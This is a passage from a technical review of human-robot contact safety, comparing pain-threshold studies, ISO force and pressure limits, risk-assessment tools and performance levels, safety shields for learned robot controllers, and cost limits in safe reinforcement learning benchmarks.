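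In simulation, the shielded robot never hit the person while it was moving. The unshielded robot did so in about 20 per cent of runs, and a large penalty for collisions did not improve its training. Both robots reached their goal about 65 per cent of the time. When the person stood in the direct path, only the shielded robot learned to go around.

That shield allowed no contact with a moving robot. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield that allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below a limit for the body part and the shape of the tool. The limit is 1.6 joules for a blunt part striking the chest, the same energy as in the worked example, and 0.02 joules for an edge that traps a hand. This shield also works out whether the robot could trap the person against a table or between two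 of its own links.

To measure how much safety rules reduce performance, the study recorded six people doing five tasks beside a stationary robot, then simulated how far the robot would have moved under different rules. The table shows the distance with a blunt tool as a share of the distance with no safety rule.

| Rule | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
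| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop before any contact is possible | 59.2% |
| Limit energy, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Limit energy, distinguishing clamping from free impact | 92.6% |

The old fixed speed limit therefore slowed robots far more than limits based on the human body do. Thumm and colleagues argue that it also protected people less, because even a light robot with a sharp tool can injure someone at 0.25 m/s.

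They checked the clamping limits with a commercial force-measuring device for four tool shapes and five body parts, and no reading exceeded its limit. For free impacts, they had the robot strike a pendulum and calculated the energy from how high the pendulum swung. Every result was below the limit, and at higher speeds far below it. This is weaker evidence than the clamping tests, because the pendulum's swing shows only the energy it received, and the robot may have had more.

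The guarantee is a mathematical proof that the robot's energy stays within the limit whenever contact is possible, so it applies at every moment, unlike a cost limit on an average. It depends on several assumptions:

- Sensors locate the person within a known error and delay.
- The robot follows its planned path within a known error.
- No part of the body approaches at more than 1.6 m/s.
- The person doesn't actively move into a harmful contact.

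The speed assumption is the most doubtful. ISO 13855 uses 2 m/s for a reaching arm, as Thumm and Althoff did in 2022, but Davis and colleagues measured hands moving much faster. The proof also covers only the initial impact, so a separate program, which reacts within 100 milliseconds, has to release a trapped person.

The limit for the face has a different problem, because ISO's energy and force tables are inconsistent. Thumm and colleagues took 0.11 joules from the energy table, which corresponds to a force of 130 N at the face's stiffness of 75 N/mm. The force table allows only 65 N on the face, or 0.028 joules, with no increase for impacts, whereas the energy table seems to double the force limit for them. A robot proven to stay within the energy limit can therefore still exceed the force limit.

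Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues applied the method to controllers that learn by imitating human demonstrations (*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, 2025). Their filter slows the robot along its intended path instead of steering it away from the person, because a detour can take the controller into situations not covered in its training. They tested the filter on sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a hand and putting a fork into a mouth. The fork task had a kinetic energy limit of 0.001 joules, which a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg reaches at about 2 cm/s.

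Without the filter, the robots broke the safety rules 56 per cent of the time. A violation meant that contact at that moment would have been unsafe, whether or not any occurred. With the filter, the robots never broke the rules, and their success rate was 80 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without it. In the sorting runs, robots using a rival filter that pushed them away from the person succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the first filter. The feeding results come from tests on a printed face with a hole for the mouth, though the researchers also demonstrated the task on a real person.

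However, the filter needs a form of motor control that lowered performance. In separate simulations, success fell from 91 to 70 per cent when the researchers switched to that control with the filter still off. Turning the filter on then made almost no difference.

*ContactRL* (2025) includes contact force in the reward used to train a controller, and adds a filter that caps kinetic energy. The trained controller broke the force limit in 0.2 per cent of simulated cases. With the filter, the force stayed below 10 N in 360 real handovers, against a limit of 50 N. But an energy cap guarantees a force limit only for a known stiffness, because the same energy produces more force on a forehead than on an abdomen.

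*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checks a factory robot with learned control against the energy limits that Thumm and colleagues used. The robot's peak energy near people was 0.295 joules, below the 0.49 joules allowed for a blunt blow to the hand. The robot worked below head height, so the check left out the face. To meet the face limit of 0.11 joules as well, it would have to slow from 70 to about 43 per cent of its normal speed. To meet ISO's 65 N limit, it would have to slow to about 22 per cent.

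## Repeating the pain measurements and revising the standards

By the time ISO published its contact limits in 2016, researchers at Fraunhofer IFF in Magdeburg had begun work on replacements. Behrens and Pliske explain that the work was meant to refine the limits published by the German accident insurers and to supply values for the revision of ISO/TS 15066. Between 2015 and 2019, the team tested 112 people at all of ISO's 29 body sites except the neck muscle.

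The Mainz researchers had measured only clamping, using a small, fairly sharp plunger. The Magdeburg team borrowed the same machine and copied the plunger, and added a foam disc 30 mm wide to represent blunt parts of a robot. For impacts, the team swung a pendulum weighing about 6.5 or 16.5 kg into the subject, usually 0.05 m/s faster each time, until the subject said "stop". The pain threshold had to lie between the last two blows, so the team used the midpoint. Subjects wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow.

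The doctors advising the team wanted it to test arms and legs first. The team moved on to the trunk and head only after confirming that pain began well below the forces that cause injury. The tests produced about 29,000 observations and caused no injuries, not even slight ones.

### How the workforce changes the limit

The team fitted a curve to the thresholds at each site to estimate how many people would feel pain at a given load. A log-logistic distribution fitted best at most sites. It resembles a bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale, so it has no negative values and leaves room for a few people with very high thresholds. The load at which a share *q* of the group feels pain is:

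$$y_q = e^{\beta_0+\beta_1 x}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *x* is the proportion of men in the group, from 0 to 1. The constant β<sub>0</sub> sets the median for women, β<sub>1</sub> sets how much higher the median is for men, and α sets how widely people differ. The researchers treated sex as relevant at 14 of 24 sites, counting both hands together, and ignored it at the rest.

For a blunt object pressing on the breastbone, they estimated β<sub>0</sub> = 3.61, β<sub>1</sub> = 0.64 and α = 0.30. The formula then gives these limits:

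| Percentile used as the limit | All women | 70% men | All men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 19 N | 30 N | 36 N |
| 25th | 27 N | 42 N | 50 N |
| 50th | 37 N | 58 N | 70 N |
| 75th | 51 N | 80 N | 97 N |

The same measurements therefore support any limit from 19 to 97 N, depending on whom a committee wants to protect. The team proposed 80 N, the 75th percentile for a workforce that is 30 per cent women, although women's real share in European manufacturing is lower. It chose the 75th percentile because ISO had used it for its pressure limits. A limit set there lets three-quarters of people feel pain. ISO did not explain why it accepted this, and the team offered no new argument for it.

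At 80 N, the model predicts that 93 per cent of women and 61 per cent of men would feel pain. In a workforce that is 70 per cent male, those figures imply that about 70 per cent of workers would feel pain. The model gives 75 per cent because it shifts a single curve according to the proportion of men instead of combining a curve for each sex. This error is small compared with the 32-point difference between the sexes. The researchers did not test the chest muscle on women, "out of respect for personal boundaries", so the proposed limit there rests on data from men, although it is listed for a mixed workforce.

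Most of the proposed clamping forces were lower than ISO's. The breastbone limit would fall from 140 to 80 N and the shoulder joint limit from 210 to 60 N. The limits for the fingers, palm, back of the hand and shin would rise slightly.

### Why the Mainz pressures did not replicate

The team tested a control group of 11 of the 112 subjects with the Mainz plunger so that it could compare the results directly. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average about 2.8 times as high as the Magdeburg pressures, an average deviation of 181 per cent of the Magdeburg value. The largest deviation, 584 per cent, was at the abdomen, where Mainz reported 335 N/cm² and Magdeburg 49. The two sets of results agreed well at the forehead and the pelvic bone, where there is little soft tissue.

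The sample was small, so its estimates are rough. The 75th percentile for the forehead, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 252 N/cm², a range that includes ISO's limit of 130. But the range for the abdomen is 37 to 81 N/cm², far below ISO's limit of 140, so chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

A labelling error can't explain the gap either. In a 2019 article, the Mainz researchers gave the same values for the 80th percentile that they had published in 2014 for the 90th. The Magdeburg team suspected that the 2019 label was wrong and treated the values as 90th percentiles. If the 2019 label is right, the true 90th percentiles from Mainz are even higher and the gap is wider.

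The forces suggest where the problem lies. This table sets the medians that Behrens and Pliske report for the control group beside the Mainz medians for the same two sites:

| Median pain threshold | Mainz | Magdeburg |
|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle, force | 15 N | 14 N |
| Chewing muscle, peak pressure | 66 N/cm² | 26 N/cm² |
| Finger pad, force | 58 N | 47 N |
| Finger pad, peak pressure | 185 N/cm² | 53 N/cm² |

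People in the two cities felt pain at similar forces under plungers of the same size, so the roughly threefold difference in pressure probably comes from how the two teams measured or processed the pressures.

Both teams recorded pressure with a thin film on the plunger, but the film did not cover the rounded corners. The Mainz team filled these gaps with straight lines between neighbouring readings, while the Magdeburg team used smooth curves and then scaled all the readings so that they added up to the measured force. The Magdeburg team also pointed out that the Mainz figure of 335 N/cm² for the abdomen is physically implausible. If at least 1 cm² of the plunger was pressing on soft tissue that spreads the load evenly, that pressure would need a force of about 335 N, but the Mainz team reported 36 N.

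This is a strong reason to doubt the Mainz pressures over soft tissue, but it does not prove the Magdeburg pressures right. The Magdeburg team started a computer simulation to check its estimates for the corners, but stopped because the budget could not cover it. The team's scaling step also tends to lower the peak pressures.

The disagreement matters because ISO took its pressure limits from the Mainz measurements. An engineer who measures a robot's pressure with a different film, or processes the readings differently, may get a much lower figure for the same contact. The robot could then meet the limit while pressing considerably harder than the Mainz subjects tolerated.

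### The Korean results

Two Korean studies of clamping produced results closer to Magdeburg's than to Mainz's. In the table, the ISO column lists the limits based on the Mainz data, and the other columns list 75th percentiles for pressure. The Magdeburg figures are the rounded values that the team proposed.

| Clamping pressure, N/cm² | ISO | Park and colleagues, 2019 | Magdeburg | Han and colleagues, 2022 |
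|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 124 | 110 | 54 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 91 | 50 | 35 |
| Back of the hand | 190 | 234 | 170 | 136 |
| Thigh | 250 | 94 | 70 | 64 |
| Shin | 220 | 145 | 130 | 95 |
| Calf | 210 | 99 | 70 | 51 |

When the Magdeburg team recalculated its 90th percentiles for an all-male group, the results differed from those of Park and colleagues by an average of only 20 per cent. Some were higher and some lower, whereas the Mainz pressures were higher at nearly every site.

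The studies defined pain differently. The Magdeburg researchers told their subjects to stop when pressure turned into slight pain. Park and colleagues asked for pain of 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, which they described to subjects as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door, and as the point in a massage beyond which you feel you will be injured. These instructions probably account for some of their higher thresholds. A dermatologist who examined 4,050 photographs of the skin found dents in 44 per cent and redness in 31 per cent, but no mark lasted until the next day.

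Han and colleagues tested 40 men in their twenties, recording in each trial the pressure at which pain began and the highest pressure the man could bear. ISO's limits fell between these two pressures at all 29 body sites, so pressure at the limit would cause these men some pain, but not more than they could bear.

### Is an impact half as painful?

The Magdeburg team's measurements can also be compared with ISO's factor of two for impacts. At the 75th percentile, people tolerated 1.4 to 5.6 times as much pressure in an impact as in clamping, and 1.1 to 2.7 times as much force. (Dividing the published pressure limits for impacts by those for clamping gives a range of 1.2 to 4.7.) These ratios compare different groups of people, so some of the variation is due to who took part.

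Doubling the clamping limit to get the impact limit is often conservative for pressure but usually not for force, where the ratio of the fitted impact limit to the fitted clamping limit is below two at 19 of the 24 sites and averages about 1.8. On the upper arm muscle, the force limit for an impact is only about a fifth higher than for clamping. For pain from blunt objects, the Magdeburg force measurements do not support the German insurers' view that the factor of two is conservative, and BGIA's older multipliers of up to 1.5 look more reasonable in comparison.

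*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) reports a separate test of impacts on the upper arm and thigh of 37 Korean men, by a group that included a researcher from Fraunhofer IFF. The pain thresholds were lower than ISO's limits but higher than the Magdeburg thresholds. The Magdeburg researchers had strapped the limb in place and struck it with a small disc, whereas this group left the limb free and used a wider metal surface. The group also found that a wedge caused pain at lower forces than a cylinder did. The paper concludes that a single force limit for each part of the body may not suit robots of every shape.

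### New limits need new stiffness values

A committee could not have replaced ISO's force limits with the Magdeburg ones and left the rest of the standard unchanged, because ISO's speed formula and the devices that test robots both rely on the stiffness of the body. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, note that nobody had verified ISO's stiffness values on people. They warn that combining new limits with old stiffness values would give incorrect results and could endanger workers.

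They derived new stiffness values from the pendulum tests by plotting the force of each blow against how far the tissue compressed. Tissue usually starts soft and then stiffens, and they used the slope of the stiffer part. Because the foam disc also compressed, they could use only the tests with the metal plunger, and they scaled those curves up to the force limits for blunt contact. This scaling assumes that pain depends on how far the tissue compresses, whatever the size of the object.

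In ISO's formula, a robot's permitted speed is proportional to force and inversely proportional to the square root of stiffness. The last two columns show the resulting new speed as a percentage of the present one, assuming the masses stay the same.

| Site | ISO impact force and stiffness | Magdeburg impact force and stiffness | New force, old stiffness | New force, new stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
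| Chewing muscle | 65 N, 75 N/mm | 70 N, 16 N/mm | 108% | 233% |
| Breastbone | 280 N, 25 N/mm | 110 N, 25.6 N/mm | 39% | 39% |
| Abdomen | 220 N, 10 N/mm | 80 N, 1.7 N/mm | 36% | 88% |
| Back of the hand | 280 N, 75 N/mm | 250 N, 48 N/mm | 89% | 112% |
| Shin | 260 N, 60 N/mm | 270 N, 143.5 N/mm | 104% | 67% |

An engineer who updated only the force for the shin would let the robot move about 55 per cent too fast. Updating only the force for the abdomen would make the robot needlessly slow. Even with both values updated, a robot that might hit the breastbone would have to slow to about two-fifths of its present speed.

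### Should the limit prevent pain or injury?

That loss of speed is the main argument against basing limits on pain. The Magdeburg researchers cited early findings that limits set at the onset of bruising or swelling would be about three times as high as limits set at the onset of pain, and they called for discussion of allowing slightly more severe contact in future standards. Han and colleagues proposed setting the limit at the maximum bearable pain, which they expected to raise productivity at relatively little risk.

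Their results give this proposal some support. On the breastbone, the 75th percentile for force was 50 N at the onset of pain and 235 N at the maximum, yet few of the men bruised and none needed treatment. However, the paper is inconsistent about how severe the skin reactions were. The text reports no reaction of grade 3 or above, but the captions to two photographs describe grade 3 purpura, a purple discolouration from bleeding under the skin. The subjects were also healthy men in their twenties who could stop the machine at any moment.

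The factor of three is weakly supported because only one pilot study had examined the onset of injury in several people. It would also allow less extra speed than it seems to. If everybody bruises at three times their own pain threshold, tripling the proposed 80 N limit for the breastbone to 240 N would bruise the same three-quarters of the workforce who feel pain at 80 N. To keep nine in ten workers from bruising, the limit would have to be 90 N, three times the 10th percentile pain threshold of 30 N. That is hardly more than the 80 N limit based on pain.

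A committee would find it much harder to defend a limit at which most people are injured than one at which most feel a moment of pain. If it changes the endpoint from pain to injury, it therefore also has to lower the percentile, which removes much of the gain in speed. As with the Mainz results, the calculation would change if people who feel pain early don't also bruise early.

### What ISO adopted in 2025

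ISO had the Magdeburg results for about five years before it published the new ISO 10218-2 in February 2025, but Zanella and colleagues report that it kept the old numbers. The values it had called provisional in 2016 therefore became part of a full International Standard, though still in an informative annex.

The reason is not on record. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) says that the revision took nearly eight years. The changes it lists include clearer safety requirements, new robot classes and cybersecurity, but no new contact limits. ISO (2025) does not discuss the choice in its summary of the standard either.

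There were good reasons to wait, though nothing shows that the committee relied on them. The studies disagreed about pressure, and new force limits would have required new stiffness values and changes to test devices already in use. Many existing robots would also have had to slow down. But keeping the old table meant keeping pressure limits based on measurements that a later team could not reproduce.

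### A limit that depends on how often contact happens

In 2018 another ISO committee, responsible for machinery in general, circulated a draft standard, ISO 21260, for any machine that may touch people, including powered doors and height-adjustable desks. The draft sorted short contacts into frequent, occasional and rare, so that a designer could weigh how often contact happened against the risk and the benefit to society. Where a standard for a particular kind of machine had its own contact limits, those took precedence.

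The draft never became a standard. According to DIN, the German standards body, a project began in April 2020 to produce a technical report instead, which could not contain requirements. In October 2020, CEN, the European standards organisation, decided to abandon its parallel version, *prEN ISO 21260* (2018).

ISO's *Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025), the version that went to a vote that year, has one set of limits for contact at any frequency and a higher set for contact with the same person at most once a day. It gives the same values for the whole body up to the shoulders and rules out contact above the shoulders. The table compares its pressure limits with those for robots.

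| Pressure limit | Clamping | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| ISO robot limits, breastbone | 120 N/cm² | 240 N/cm² |
| Magdeburg proposal, breastbone | 50 N/cm² | 80 N/cm² |
| Machinery draft, at most once a day | 54 N/cm² | 150 N/cm² |
| Machinery draft, any frequency | 28 N/cm² | 56 N/cm² |

Two committees of the same organisation thus arrived at clamping limits that differ by more than a factor of four. The machinery draft places its lower limits below the level that causes pain. It describes the once-a-day impact limit as acceptable but with a greater risk of slight injuries such as minor bruises. Its force limits, which range from 22 to 120 N, add little information because each is the pressure limit multiplied by the smallest contact area in the draft, 0.8 cm².

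Counting contacts makes sense because someone might accept a knock once a year but not every ten minutes. ISO's robot table doesn't account for this. A cost limit in reinforcement learning counts events but usually doesn't cap the severity of each one, whereas the machinery draft limits both number and severity. Compliance is hard to check because a machine can rarely identify whom it has touched, so the designer has to predict how often each worker will be hit. Once a day is also a generous allowance for a contact that may leave a bruise.

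Voting on the technical report closed on 18 September 2025. Certifico's *ISO/TR 21260* (2025) showed it being prepared for publication as of the next day. But on 6 October ISO recorded that the report had gone back to the committee, and no later stage is on record.

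## Risk assessment and how often a safety function may fail

A contact limit protects people only while the equipment that enforces it works. If a force sensor sticks or a relay jams, the robot may press as hard as its motors allow. Standards therefore also limit how often a safety function may fail. A safety function is a protective action whose failure could immediately increase the risk, such as stopping when a door opens.

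### Design, safeguards and information

ISO 12100 is the general standard for assessing the risks of machines. As Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues explain in *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery* (2018), the designer first determines the limits of the machine, such as what people will use it for and how they might misuse it. The designer then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, the designer reduces it and assesses the machine again.

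According to the sensor maker Leuze, designers reducing risk must exhaust the possibilities for changing the machine itself before they turn to technical safeguards. Information, such as warnings and instructions, comes last. For a robot beside a worker, this means first choosing a lighter arm or rounding its edges, then adding a fence or a force-limiting function, and finally putting up a sign. A lighter arm still reduces risk if the robot's controller crashes, when a force-limiting function may stop working.

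ISO 12100 doesn't specify how reliable a safety function must be. TechOverflow's *What justifies the choice of either ISO 13849 or IEC 62061?* (2026) quotes the ISO 12100 clause on control systems, which calls for "a sufficient amount of risk reduction" and refers the designer to either ISO 13849 or IEC 62061.

### One robot task on the risk graph

ISO 13849-1 turns a judgement about risk into a required performance level, from a (the least reliable) to e. The designer answers three questions on a decision tree called a risk graph. Phoenix Contact, which makes industrial electronics, gives the possible answers:

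- **Severity:** slight injury, or serious injury including death.
- **Exposure:** seldom or short, or frequent or long.
- **Avoidance:** possible under specific conditions, or hardly possible.

Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues (2015), in *From risks to requirements*, set out the graph as a table:

| Severity | Avoidable, seldom exposed | Avoidable, often exposed | Hardly avoidable, seldom exposed | Hardly avoidable, often exposed |
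|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | a | b | b | c |
| Serious | c | d | d | e |

In one example used by Gauthier and colleagues in 2018, a worker changes the tools on a lathe while the robot that feeds it waits on standby. The worker does this ten-minute job twice in each eight-hour shift. The robot has an ordinary controller, not one built for safety, and a fault could start the robot. It moves at about 2 m/s, and the worker has their back to it and wears hearing protection.

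The robot could kill the worker, so the potential injury is serious. The worker is exposed for 20 minutes of a 480-minute shift, or about 4 per cent, which counts as seldom. The worker could hardly avoid a fast robot that they can't see or hear coming. The required performance level is therefore d. Phoenix Contact notes that the designer may go down one level if the hazardous event is unlikely, but that would be hard to justify with an ordinary controller.

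The cell therefore needs a function that keeps the robot still while the worker is at the lathe, and this function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, unlike a fault that only stops the robot unnecessarily.

The next table lists the range that ISO 13849-1 assigns to each level. The last column converts that range into expected failures per year for 1,000 robots, each running for 4,000 hours with one safety function.

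| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected failures in the fleet per year |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 40 to 400 |
| b | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 12 to 40 |
| c | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 4 to 12 |
| d | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.04 to 0.4 |

At the upper end of level d, a single robot would lose its protection about once in 250 years, but the fleet would have four such failures every year. Most would injure nobody, because for someone to be hurt, the robot would also have to start by mistake while a worker was within reach.

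### How much of the scale is convention

The bands follow IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), each covering a factor of ten. According to the German industry association ZVEI, IEC 62061 took its basic features and terms from IEC 61508, while ISO 13849-1 combined the probabilities with its own categories, which describe how a circuit is built. Level d corresponds to SIL 2 and level e to SIL 3. Levels b and c share SIL 1, and the boundary between them, 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, is roughly the midpoint of that band on a logarithmic scale. The boundaries are convenient divisions of the scale and were not derived from injury data.

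A committee could instead derive the permitted rate from a tolerable risk:

$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{R}{E\times A}$$

Here λ<sub>max</sub> is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures, *R* is the tolerable rate of injury, *E* is the share of time a person is exposed, and *A* is the chance they can't avoid harm. The formula assumes that every failure immediately creates a dangerous movement. If people tolerated one death per 100 million hours, and the lathe worker could never avoid the robot, the permitted rate would be 10<sup>−8</sup>/0.042, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. That falls within level d, but a tolerable rate ten times higher or lower would give a different level.

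The risk graph doesn't specify *R*. CENELEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024), a European technical report, has an annex on extracting tolerable risk limits from existing tools, with the risk graph as one example.

The graph is uneven, judging by the upper ends of its bands. Moving from seldom to often exposed cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten for a slight, avoidable injury, but by only about three for a serious, avoidable one. Moving from a slight injury to a serious one cuts the rate by a factor of between 10 and 33. This implies that a death is at most 33 times as bad as a bruise, which few people would defend if asked directly. The graph also gives a lost finger and a death the same weight.

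Malm and colleagues quote an ISO guidance document that defends rough methods on the grounds that "risk assessments are not scientific exercises" and that resources are better spent on reducing risks than on refining the ratings. This is reasonable when extra protection is cheap. Malm and colleagues reply that a wrong rating can still lead to a dangerous or expensive machine.

Engineers can calculate the failure rate a safety function achieves much more precisely than the rate it is required to meet. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) offers a more precise method for calculating the achieved rate, based on Markov models, which track how a system moves between working and failed states. The required rate still comes from the three two-way choices on the graph.

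### Different tools and different people

Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012), in *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery*, tested how much a risk estimate depends on the tool used. They applied each of 31 tools, drawn from standards, safety guides and companies, to the same 20 hazardous situations. Two teams made the estimates separately and then settled their few differences, so the remaining variation came from the tools.

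To compare the results, they converted each tool's levels to a scale ending at 100 per cent. The average across the 20 situations ranged from 37.5 per cent with one tool to 91.7 per cent with another. In 16 of the 20 situations, at least one tool gave its lowest rating and another gave its highest. One of these was the lathe task, which 16 tools rated at their highest level and one at its lowest.

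The conversion exaggerates some of the differences, because a tool with only two levels can't score below 50 per cent. But the conversion isn't the reason one tool puts a situation in its bottom level and another puts the same situation in its top level. Two tools printed as examples in the same ISO guidance document averaged 50.8 and 91.7 per cent.

The lower of those two was a risk graph with two levels of severity, like the one in ISO 13849-1. The researchers recommended three to five levels, because a tool with two levels can't distinguish an amputated fingertip from a death.

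In the 2018 study, Gauthier and colleagues asked 25 safety advisers, engineers and maintenance or safety staff to rate four machines on 11 scales, six for severity and five for probability. On average, 83 per cent of participants chose the most common answer for severity, but only 49 per cent did so for probability. For the lathe task, the figures were 74 to 100 per cent for severity and 33 to 54 per cent for probability, depending on the scale.

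Better wording did not ensure agreement, which averaged just 46 per cent on the one probability scale that the researchers considered free of flaws. This scale had six levels, more than the others, which makes agreement harder, but participants also complained that they could not tell whose "life cycle" its definitions referred to.

Severity was harder to judge when the injury was moderate. In one case, a driverless vehicle could cause bruising or a simple fracture. On a two-level scale, 40 per cent of participants rated the injury slight and 60 per cent rated it serious. In ISO 13849-1, that choice alone changes the required performance level by two steps.

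Malm and colleagues tested the methods in ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 by having 17 people use both to rate nine hazards in one robot cell. For two of the hazards, the answers under ISO 13849-1 covered every level from a to e, so the highest permitted failure rate varied by a factor of 1,000. One of these hazards was a robot dropping a product. Two experts had put it at level e, but only two of the 17 participants agreed, and the most common answer was b.

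For another hazard, an unexpected start, the experts chose level a. None of the participants did, and most chose c or d. The researchers think the participants overlooked an instruction telling technicians to padlock the door open before entering. The experts may have been wrong, but the participants also disagreed with one another.

The researchers ran a similar test with mobile machines such as loaders. Together, the two tests produced 299 pairs of ratings, each from one person or group judging one hazard by both standards. The ratings matched in only 51 per cent of pairs, although designers are free to use either standard.

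The lathe task shows how this can happen. IEC 62061 adds up scores for exposure, probability and avoidance. On the scales listed in Pilz's *IEC 62061*, the worker's exposure scores 4. If the assessor rates an unexpected start as "possible", that adds 3, and rating avoidance as "rarely" possible adds another 3. The total of 10 requires SIL 2, which matches level d. If the assessor instead rates avoidance as "impossible", it adds 5 rather than 3, and the total of 12 requires SIL 3, which corresponds to a failure rate at least ten times lower.

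Participants in the VTT tests had little time and limited information, whereas a real team could ask questions and visit the machine. Clearer descriptions seemed to help, since participants' answers under ISO 13849-1 matched the reference answers more often when the text was easier to read. But a real team also has a deadline and a budget, which may influence its answers.

### Class I and Class II robots

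A committee can avoid some of this disagreement by making the judgement itself. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists default levels from ISO 10218-2:2025, including c for an emergency stop and d for a protective stop, which can be triggered by safeguards such as an interlocked door. The function that holds a robot to reduced speed must also meet level d by default, so the 250 mm/s limit now comes with a limit on how often that function may fail.

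For the robot itself, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the new edition of ISO 10218-1, introduces two classes with different requirements for safety functions. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, describe the thresholds from the final draft. A Class I robot must meet all three of these conditions:

- Its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg.
- Its tool can't move faster than 250 mm/s.
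- It can't exert more than 50 N in a standard test.

All other robots are Class II. The conditions apply to what the robot can physically do, so a manufacturer can't put a powerful arm in Class I by limiting its speed in software. Under the 2006 standard, meeting one of three limits was enough.

The safety functions of a Class I robot need only performance level b. A Class II robot needs level d, as all robots did under the 2011 edition. That edition also required category 3, a design in which no single fault disables the function. The new edition allows simpler circuits if they have fewer than 4.43 × 10<sup>−7</sup> dangerous failures per hour. Ferraro and colleagues don't explain the source of this unusually exact figure. In the fleet of 1,000 robots, this limit allows about 1.8 dangerous failures a year, compared with up to 40 for Class I.

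The reasoning behind the classes is sound, because a robot that can't seriously hurt anyone doesn't need as reliable a stop. It is less clear whether the thresholds guarantee that a robot can't seriously hurt anyone. A force of 50 N is below every force limit in ISO's table. Ferraro and colleagues say it is also below the Mainz study's limits for the onset of pain on every part of the body, but nine out of ten people in that study felt pain in the chewing muscle at 26 N or less.

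The test may also miss the force of an impact. It measures clamping force, which the final draft doesn't clearly define. Ferraro and colleagues take it to mean the force on a trapped body part. By ISO's collision formula, an arm with 10 kg of moving parts and no load, travelling at 250 mm/s, would hit a face with a peak force of about 105 N, above ISO's limit of 65 N.

The class also doesn't depend on the tool, because ISO 10218-1 covers the robot without attachments. A small robot holding a blade can therefore still be Class I. The company that builds the complete system must assess the blade and may find that the system needs a stop at level d. If that stop depends on the robot's own level b function, it can't reach level d, so the company may have to add a separate stop.

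### A failure rate and an average cost

A safety function at level d should stop the robot whenever needed, and the limit on its failure rate applies to breakdowns of the function. A benchmark cost limit of 25 permits unsafe behaviour for 2.5 per cent of the time even when nothing has broken. A factory robot held to the same limit could be unsafe for 90 seconds in every hour and still comply.

However, a failure rate doesn't limit how long protection is missing after a failure. Suppose a Class I robot's stop has 10<sup>−5</sup> dangerous failures per hour, doesn't monitor itself, and is tested only once a year, after 4,000 hours of operation. A failure then goes unnoticed for 2,000 hours on average, so the stop is unavailable about 2 per cent of the time. Testing it after every 16-hour day would reduce this to 0.008 per cent. An hour without protection can cause harm only if someone needs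 the stop during that hour, whereas every step that adds to the benchmark's cost is itself unsafe.

The failure rate also leaves out mistakes in the limit itself. Engineers calculate the rate from the design of the circuit, the lifetimes of its parts and the share of faults that the system detects, so a controller that reliably enforces the wrong force limit would still meet the required failure rate. Malm and colleagues cite a 1999 study of incidents involving programmable electronic systems, which traced 40 per cent of the contributing faults to the stage when people specify the safety requirements.

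A learned controller's mistakes are more like these errors than like the failure of a worn-out relay. A controller that chooses a dangerous movement in one situation is likely to choose it again when that situation recurs, so its hourly failure rate depends on how often the situation arises. An engineer could more easily assign a performance level to a separate shield that checks the controller's movements, as long as the hardware running the shield meets that level and the shield's rules are correct.

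## Costs in reinforcement learning benchmarks

In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues first applied the cost limit of 25 to three simulated robots in an arena. They gave each robot one of three tasks: driving or walking to a goal, pressing the right button, or pushing a box to a target. The arena contains hazards (circles on the floor that the robot should not enter), vases (small blocks it should not touch or move) and pillars (rigid posts it should not hit). Some tasks add wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, a run of 1,000 time steps, so the robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

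Every unsafe step has a cost of 1, so crossing a circle on the floor has the same cost as hitting a pillar, and hitting a pillar and a vase in the same step has the same cost as hitting only one of them.

Ray and colleagues' software supplies the costs but no limit, because they thought the human designer of a system should choose it. They needed a limit for their own experiments, so they used 25 for all 18 tasks that had a cost. Other researchers then kept using 25, although Ray and colleagues had not presented it as a standard.

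### The same limit on different tasks

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) sets the cost limit to 25 in three collections of tasks. Episodes had 1,000 steps in one collection, as in Safety Gym, and varied in length in another. A limit of 25 would allow a robot to be unsafe for 2.5 per cent of a 1,000-step episode, but 5 per cent of a 500-step episode.

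Their algorithm has a setting, α, that controls how strongly it favours staying under the limit, and they used a different α for each collection. They acknowledge that with the lowest value, the robots often exceeded 25 but earned much more reward. Here 25 is a target, whereas a factory robot that often exceeded ISO's force limits would fail its test.

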